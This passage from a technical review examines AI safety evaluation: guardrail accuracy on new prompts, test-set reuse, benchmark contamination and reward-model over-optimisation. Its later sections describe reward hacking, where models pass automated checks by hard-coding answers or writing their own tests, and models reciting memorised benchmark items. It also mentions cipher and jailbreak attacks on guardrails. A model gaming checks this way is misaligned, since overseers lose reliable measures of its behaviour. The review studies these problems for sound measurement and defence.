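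Looking at harmful prompts alone removes this effect. The published totals determine how many of these prompts each guardrail caught in each set, apart from a small uncertainty about the ten new benign prompts.

| Guardrail | Reported gap in points | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
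| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B show little or no remaining gap, but that does not make either a good guardrail, since random guessing would also produce no gap. The Granite model missed half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged about a third of the benign ones. For Qwen3Guard-8B, a fall of 53 to 62 points remains, which class balance cannot explain.

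Difficulty might explain much of it. Young wrote many of the new prompts to sound legitimate, for instance by presenting a harmful request as part of a job or a research project. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was 77% for prompts framed as research and 97% for prompts framed as business. The public prompts were not all easy either. The error rate was 9% to 28% for the categories of one standard benchmark but 57% for jailbreaks collected online.

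Some of the new prompts may not belong in a test of general safety. For example, Young expected guardrails to block attempts to get round a shop's refund rules, but a guardrail that screens for violence, weapons or hate speech could reasonably allow them.

The ranking of the guardrails also changed, which a uniform increase in difficulty would not explain. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was well behind Qwen3Guard-8B on the public prompts but ahead on the new ones. Qwen3Guard may have been fitted more closely to public data. But Granite was also much more likely to flag prompts in general (it flagged 34% of benign prompts, compared with Qwen3Guard's 9%), which helps on a set that is almost entirely harmful.

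### Other guardrail tests from 2026

Another test of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard suggests that unfamiliar prompts alone need not cause a collapse in accuracy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested it on unreleased Russian prompts that paired harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics. Qwen3Guard missed 8% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign ones. On disguised text, such as Russian words written in Latin letters, it missed 15% and wrongly flagged 5%.

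A guardrail's catch rate can also differ widely between two public datasets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that a smaller Qwen guardrail caught every harmful prompt from one public dataset but only 55% from another. Four other guardrails caught at least 99% in both. The Qwen guardrail can also label a prompt "controversial", and its overall catch rate was 84% when this label counted as unsafe but 47% when it counted as safe. Subtle prompts seem especially likely to receive this label, so counting it as safe could widen the gap between explicit public prompts and subtle new ones.

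*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for the detector protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, dropped from 1 on one test to 0 on another. The paper interprets this as memorisation, but the detector may have faced a task it was not designed for. Its developers designed it to detect prompt injection, and the test on which it scored 0 draws on a benchmark of direct requests. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught 74% of jailbreaks but none of the direct harmful requests.

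### What a matched comparison would need

To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, a tester would need four groups of harmful prompts: public and explicit, public and subtle, new and explicit, and new and subtle. Young's study mostly compares public explicit prompts with new subtle ones. Guardrails should also do badly on new explicit prompts if contamination were the main cause of the gap, and on public subtle prompts if difficulty were. About 200 independent prompts in each group would give 80% power to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%.

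People who do not know which prompts are new should judge how subtle each one is. Each group would also need benign prompts on the same topics, and the tester should report missed attacks and false alarms separately. Another way to study difficulty is to change the form of a request while keeping its content. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails this way and found that encoding prompts with ciphers and similar schemes reduced performance more than any other type of attack in the study.

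All the prompts should follow one definition of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing datasets use inconsistent categories, and provides 32,460 human-labelled examples under a single scheme. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) instead labels test examples by a vote of seven models and discards any on which fewer than four agree. This makes the labels more consistent but may remove some of the subtlest prompts.

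The tester must also check for overlap with the training data, which requires access to that data. *SingGuard-NSFA* removes test examples that nearly duplicate a training example. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27% of the Russian prompt-injection test for their own guardrail overlapped with its training data. The guardrail caught 99.9% of the attacks in that test but 88% of the same attacks in English. Both the overlap and the guardrail's mainly Russian training may have contributed to this difference.

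A developer who has the training data can run a more direct test by training a second version of the guardrail without one of the datasets, then comparing both versions on held-out prompts from that dataset. Both versions are tested on the same prompts, so difficulty and class balance cannot explain a difference between them. Fomin could repeat this for 17 datasets because each probe took only minutes to fit, but a fine-tuned guardrail would need a full training run for each dataset.

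## Reused test suites: selection and newly made copies

A developer can fit a model to a test suite without training on any of its prompts. Fine-tuning produces many candidate versions: checkpoints from different stages of training, versions with different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and versions trained on different mixtures of data. If the developer scores them all on one suite and keeps the best, its score will on average overstate its performance, for the same reason that best-subset selection makes a regression look better than it is.

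### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 400 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 2.8 points, below the true rate. A developer who picks the version with the lowest rate would therefore expect it to show a failure rate of about 7.2% on the original test and 10% on a fresh suite.

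The bias grows slowly with the number of versions, from 3.8 points for 100 versions to 4.9 for 1,000. A suite four times as large would halve the bias.

Correlated errors shrink the bias further. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so if a suite contains many of those prompts, every version looks worse by a similar amount. This shared error does not affect which version wins, so only the separate errors contribute to the bias. If the errors of every pair of versions have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 reduces it from 2.8 points to 1.4, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.9 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar, and that this lets researchers reuse a test set for longer.

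If the versions' true failure rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the measurement error, the winner will appear about 4 points better than the average version, and half of that lead will be real. Choosing by test score is therefore still a sensible way to find a good version, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as an estimate of that version's failure rate.

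*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous models' answers. The organisers allowed some companies to test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the months before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise, but four other models ranked between the two copies. A company that published only the higher score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own.

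### Choosing after seeing earlier scores

The calculation above assumes that the developer fixed all the versions before testing any of them. The developer can then reuse a test set many times. With 4,000 prompts, the standard 95% guarantee is that one measured failure rate is within 2.1 points of the true rate. For 1,000 versions, the margin that covers all the rates at once, still with 95% confidence, is only 3.6 points.

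Developers usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and the guarantee then fails. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. An entrant submits lists of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 lists, the best single list would score about 52.6%, but the combined list would score about 61%. On new questions, both would average 50%. A developer may do something similar by accident when trying many small changes to the training data, keeping each one that seemed to lower the failure rate, and then combining them.

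Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard called the Ladder, which limits how much entrants can learn about the test set. It shows a new error rate, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if that rate beats the previous best by more than the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 5 points, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. For k submissions and n questions, Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the displayed score differs from the best true error rate so far by at most a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Against an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows like √(k/n).

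The drawback is that an entrant learns nothing about a submission that is not clearly better than the last. The proven margin of error is also wide, at more than 20 percentage points for 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, even with the best choice of step. In simulations of the attack, a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically did much better, with errors no larger than chance would produce among the same number of random submissions. Extra accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee in which the number of test examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

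*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, which an analyst can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the failure rate of a new version, and the algorithm compares that quantity's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the held-out average with random noise added. An analyst can therefore use Thresholdout to check the sampling gap many times.

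Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which ensures that no answer depends much on any single example. Its scores are noisy, but with n independent held-out examples it can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, provided that the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² fully general questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution. The Ladder avoids this limit because it reports only the best score so far.

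Adaptive reuse may do less damage in practice than the attack implies. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that analysts who check only whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

These methods fit safety testing poorly. A safety team usually wants to read the failures and fix them, and reading them reveals far more about the suite than a score does. Kaggle can publish its test inputs and hide only the answers, but the prompts in a safety suite must themselves stay secret, because the right response to a harmful request is usually obvious.

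### New copies of two image benchmarks

A more direct way to look for a reuse gap is to make a second test set using the original method and score the same models on both. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions.

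Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning had fitted later models to the old test sets, their gains should have been smaller on the new images.

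The ImageNet drop depended heavily on how the researchers chose among correctly labelled images. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the intended object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when they chose images to match that set's agreement shares, and 2.1 points higher when they chose the images with the highest agreement.

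Even the matched set was harder than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that the matching itself introduced a bias. The agreement shares came from small groups of workers, so an image could seem to match the originals partly by luck, just as the best of 20 versions can win partly by luck. After they measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

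### Telling a harder copy from an overfitted model

Recht and colleagues offer a simple theory of how a harder copy affects scores. They assume that each model has a level of skill, each test item has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. If the new items are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every model, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to failure rates in a hypothetical safety suite, with a fall of 0.3.

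| Model | Failure rate on the old suite | Predicted on a harder copy | Measured on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8.9% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 16.3% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 29.4% | 30% |
| D | 5% | 8.9% | 16% |

A single change in difficulty explains why models A, B and C get worse by 4, 6 and 10 points. Model D gets worse by 11 points, only slightly more than C, but it is the outlier because a model with its old score should have failed on about 9% of the new prompts. Comparing raw drops could therefore miss an overfitted model or wrongly flag a sound one. A tester should compare each model with others that had similar scores on the old suite.

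With 1,000 independent prompts in each suite, the standard error of the difference between D's measured and predicted rates is about 1.4 points. The 7-point excess is therefore strong evidence that something specific to D is wrong, while an excess of 2 points would not be. A real test would need a wider margin, because this calculation treats the change in difficulty as known and leaves out ordinary differences in what models are good at.

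Even if every model's score drops by about as much, overfitting is not ruled out, because reuse could have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained only on data from before the suite became public is a useful control, because it cannot have learned the suite's prompts in training.

### GSM1k: different gaps for different model families

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used that control in copying GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote the copy, GSM1k, without help from language models. Its final 1,205 problems matched the original in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

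The researchers checked how closely the new problems matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

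Some models still lost up to 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Harder new problems would not explain this pattern well, particularly given the human results. The pattern within families also matters because the gap for any single model is noisy. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on two sets of about 1,200 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points.

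Zhang and colleagues then tested for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test set, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they saw in training. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop in accuracy was 0.36, which suggests that memorisation contributed to the drop but leaves much of it unexplained. One of the most overfitted models assigned the test text a relatively low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8k examples, showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8k scores, both of which can happen without the test set being in the training data.

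An overfitted model could still perform well on new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. The drop measures how much its original score overstated its ability.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has since provided much more direct evidence of memorisation. It tested four pretrained models that had not yet been fine-tuned. It gave them a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep generating text after they had answered. Some models then reproduced other test questions that were not in the input, along with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including a spelling mistake in one of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The study counted only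 complete matches, so it would have missed paraphrased or partly memorised items.

The researchers also recalculated each model's score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. These drops measure how much of a score comes from items the model can recite. They are not reuse gaps, because the model might have solved some of those items even if it had not memorised them. On GSM8k, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%. The published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of those it did not. If the unrecited problems were equally difficult and the model had not seen them in training, leakage would have added about 5 points to its score, rather than 74. However, the model may have seen some of these problems without reciting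 them.

Fine-tuned agents left similar traces. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading code. An automated judge found apparent hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

Changing the tasks gave weaker evidence. On modified versions of 89 programming tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell by 15.8 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 13.3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets this as possible overfitting, but the changes may have made the tasks harder. With so few tasks, the two drops are also too similar to single out either model.

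A secret copy of a test suite soon stops being useful once it is released. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data.

### A safety suite with practice and official prompts

In the ideal design that Recht and colleagues describe, a benchmark's creators collect twice as much data as they need, split it at random and keep one half hidden for years, so nobody has to make a new copy of the test later. They knew of no such arrangement for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but one now exists for safety. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots with single prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts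 for developers and 12,000 confidential official prompts, both drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

Because of the random draw, the two sets should be equally difficult apart from chance. If a developer used the practice prompts only to choose between versions, the official failure rate minus the practice rate would estimate the reuse gap. If the developer also trained on them, the difference would also include the sampling gap. For a model that fails on about 1% of independent prompts, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of 0.25 percentage points, small enough to reveal a gap of half a point.

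MLCommons does not appear to have published this comparison for any system. Ghosh and colleagues leave system results out of their paper and refer readers to a website that reports grades, which are too coarse to rule out a large gap. "Good", for example, covers failure rates from just over half to just under one and a half times that of a reference system, so a model's rate could more than double without changing its grade.

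Comparing the two sets would require using the same grader for both. MLCommons offers an offline practice test with an open-source grader and an online one with the private grader it uses for official results, so only the online version would give comparable rates. Even then, the private grader might be more accurate on practice prompts, because MLCommons fine-tuned the grader's component models on responses to those prompts.

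A model could also overfit and still show a small gap. The companies that wrote the prompts could write some of them as variations on a seed prompt, and a random draw can put variations of the same seed in both sets. A model that had learned to recognise a seed would then do well on the official prompts too. Random splits had the same weakness in Fomin's tests of activation probes. To detect this kind of overfitting, MLCommons would need to keep all the variations of a seed in one set or use prompts from a new supplier.

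MLCommons has started to renew its prompts more systematically. Its *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) calls for a wider range of contributors and for measures of whether the prompts are diverse enough to resist overfitting. Confidential prompts are also vulnerable because a company can record them when a tester sends them to its model. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment.

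Keeping a test's prompts secret protects it from reuse but does not widen what it covers. AILuminate's official prompts represent people who ask directly for harmful material or know a few simple tricks, and exclude expert attackers who adapt to a model's answers. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which an automated method for refining prompts raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

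## Optimising against a reward model: a gap with a fitted formula

Choosing between versions of a model by a test score makes the winner look better than it is. Fine-tuning can involve much more intensive selection, with developers adjusting a language model to raise the score a second model gives its responses. The more they raise the score, the more it tends to overstate the quality of the responses. Researchers have fitted formulas to this overstatement, and these are the closest thing to a predictable correction for fine-tuned language models.

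### Reward models and how developers use them

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the one people preferred, so that the difference between the two scores predicts the choice. Under the usual formula, if one response scores one point higher than the other, people should prefer it 73% of the time.

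Developers can then optimise against the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's parameters.

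Both methods make some responses more likely than they were under the initial model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this change. For each response from the optimised model, we divide its probability under that model by its probability under the initial model. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of these ratios, measured in nats. At 4 nats, a typical response from the optimised model is about e⁴, or 55, times as likely as it was under the initial model.

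For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the initial model's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. For one random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nu^(n−1), so

KL = ∫₀¹ nu^(n−1) log(nu^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

### Gold and proxy scores

Measuring how far a reward model misleads would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. They scaled the scores so that the initial model averaged 0 and the gold scores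 had a standard deviation of 1.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a small proxy and n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was an answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23, but its gold score was −0.34. Single questions were erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted

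best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model and method. Gao and colleagues found these forms by experiment and did not derive them. They chose the best-of-n form from results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The form predicted the new results well. The form for reinforcement learning must fail very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

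### Where the gold score peaks

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is d² = 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
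| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer who generated 60,000 responses instead of 147 would do about 400 times as much work and lose a third of the improvement. Stopping too early sacrifices little of the improvement, since ten responses already give 83% of the maximum.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the peak for best-of-n. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 nats. A small error in the fit could put the recommended stopping point far from the true one. A developer also can't reuse a stopping point from best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare different methods.

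### What the coefficients depend on

The coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. For reinforcement learning, one value of α was adequate for every size. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely improved on guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Validation loss, which would be 0.693 for a proxy that guessed, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

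Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

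They attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores mainly to two kinds of error. One is noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score times

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every point gained on the proxy is a real improvement. This kind of noise inflates the proxy score but never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This resembles a shift gap, except that the responses change rather than the prompts, and the optimisation causes the change.

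### A gap that developers must measure first

The regression factor, which also corrects an over-favourable score, can be calculated from the numbers of observations and coefficients alone, but α and β have to be fitted to measured scores. Gao and colleagues used gold scores, so a developer working with real people would need fresh human judgements of the optimised model's responses at several divergences. The developer could then use the law to extrapolate the measured gap to stronger optimisation, but not to derive the gap from how well the reward model fits its training data.

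How well a reward model fits preference data may not be enough to predict the gap. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce language models of different quality.

A further weakness is that the gold model also only approximates what people want. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading language models as the reference, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference than the training grader, but not as the truth. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead estimates coefficients from repeated ratings. Its law is local, so a developer must check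 it further before applying it to larger amounts of optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, came closer to a formula derived in advance. Suppose the quality of each possible response is an independent normal variable with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nothing in the data helps to choose among the others. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best of those 2pM responses. Combining this with a limit from the divergence K gives

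gain in gold score ≤ s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats. Further divergence cannot raise the limit, and doubling the data would raise the threshold by only 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score under best-of-n on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but √log M was significantly better for the two larger proxies. Theory predicts the growth rate, but Aouad and colleagues still had to fit the line's slope and intercept to gold scores. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict how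 far the gold score falls after its peak. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Replications and exceptions

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the initial model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on a summarisation task, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence increased, and runs with a weak constraint on divergence often peaked after a quarter of the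 training data.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its equation, and the two equations can give very different predictions beyond the range of the data. The training loss had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries. Rafailov and colleagues explain this by proving that many different models can minimise the loss, including some that favour responses absent from the data.

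Later work complicates the picture:

- **No peak in range.** *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) weakened the constraint in an online version of DPO and found that the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points. The weakest constraint tested was the best, so the experiment did not locate a safe limit on divergence.
- **Different outcomes at similar divergence.** *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar divergences without an immediate collapse.
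- **A change of method.** *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that most earlier direct methods over-optimised under a weak constraint, while its own method kept the divergence low and avoided the decline.

Theory also allows the true-reward curve to take several shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case with no decline, in which the proxy is wrong by the same amount for every response and so still ranks them correctly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the most worrying case, in which the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under a normal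 distribution. Optimisation under a KL penalty can then reach a very high proxy score with almost no real improvement over the initial model. Such errors may still be too rare to show up in the proxy's average accuracy.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the improved model's responses and repeat the process. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with open models. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting value once divergence passed about 200 nats. With retraining, it stayed positive, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

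Diminishing gains are consistent with a logarithm, but Wolf and colleagues' most reliable procedure restarted from the initial language model each round, a case Gao and colleagues did not analyse. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, the model did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds.

### Reward hacking when a program checks the answers

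For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that accepts or rejects each answer. This removes the errors of a learned reward model, but the language model may still pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that, for an accept-or-reject check with a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. Suppose a model initially answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, hacks the check 5% of the time and fails otherwise. Hacks make up a fifth of the accepted answers both before and after optimisation. As the penalty weakens, the model approaches 80% correct answers and 20% hacks. The gap between the apparent and true success rates grows from 5 points to 20, but the true success rate never falls, unlike the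 true reward on Gao's curve.

Real training is less orderly because all prompts share the same parameters, so a hack rewarded on one prompt can become more common on others. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) introduces a simulator to predict when this happens. For each training prompt, the simulator records the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response. It learns from completed reference runs how rewarding one outcome changes these probabilities across all prompts. The paper defines hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. One of its two programming environments let models write their own tests, and the other let them pass by hard-coding the answers to visible examples.

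Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of each set-up. The initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset. They also used the simulator to choose the order of training prompts. In real training, these orders delayed the onset by 96.6% on average relative to standard ones.

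Like Gao's law, the simulator needs measurements of the true outcome, here from a detector that identifies hacks. It also needs reference runs with the same prompts and loopholes, so it predicts the spread of a known hack during training but not the failure rate on new prompts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks that a program can score perfectly, so the true outcome could be measured exactly, and trained against deliberately flawed versions of that program. Training against a version that rewarded padded answers reduced true reward in every replication run, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them.

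### Laws for safety measures

Deng and colleagues' simulator comes closest to a fitted law for a safety-relevant behaviour. No published study appears to have fitted Gao's formula to the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) has some of the data needed to fit a curve, but did not fit one. It trained models to resist attacks under different KL penalties, and the share of attacks resisted rose steadily from 93.6% with a strong penalty to 99.7% with a weak one. The safety score alone would not have shown that the weakly constrained model also lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a programming benchmark. The paper suggests these losses may reflect overfitting to patterns of refusal.

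*Shape it Up!* (2025) shows, without any fitting, that fine-tuning can change the rate of harmful responses by at most √(KL/2). This limit is far too loose for most purposes. To guarantee a change of no more than one percentage point, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.0002 nats. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it rules out no change, and the best-of-n example peaked at 4 nats.

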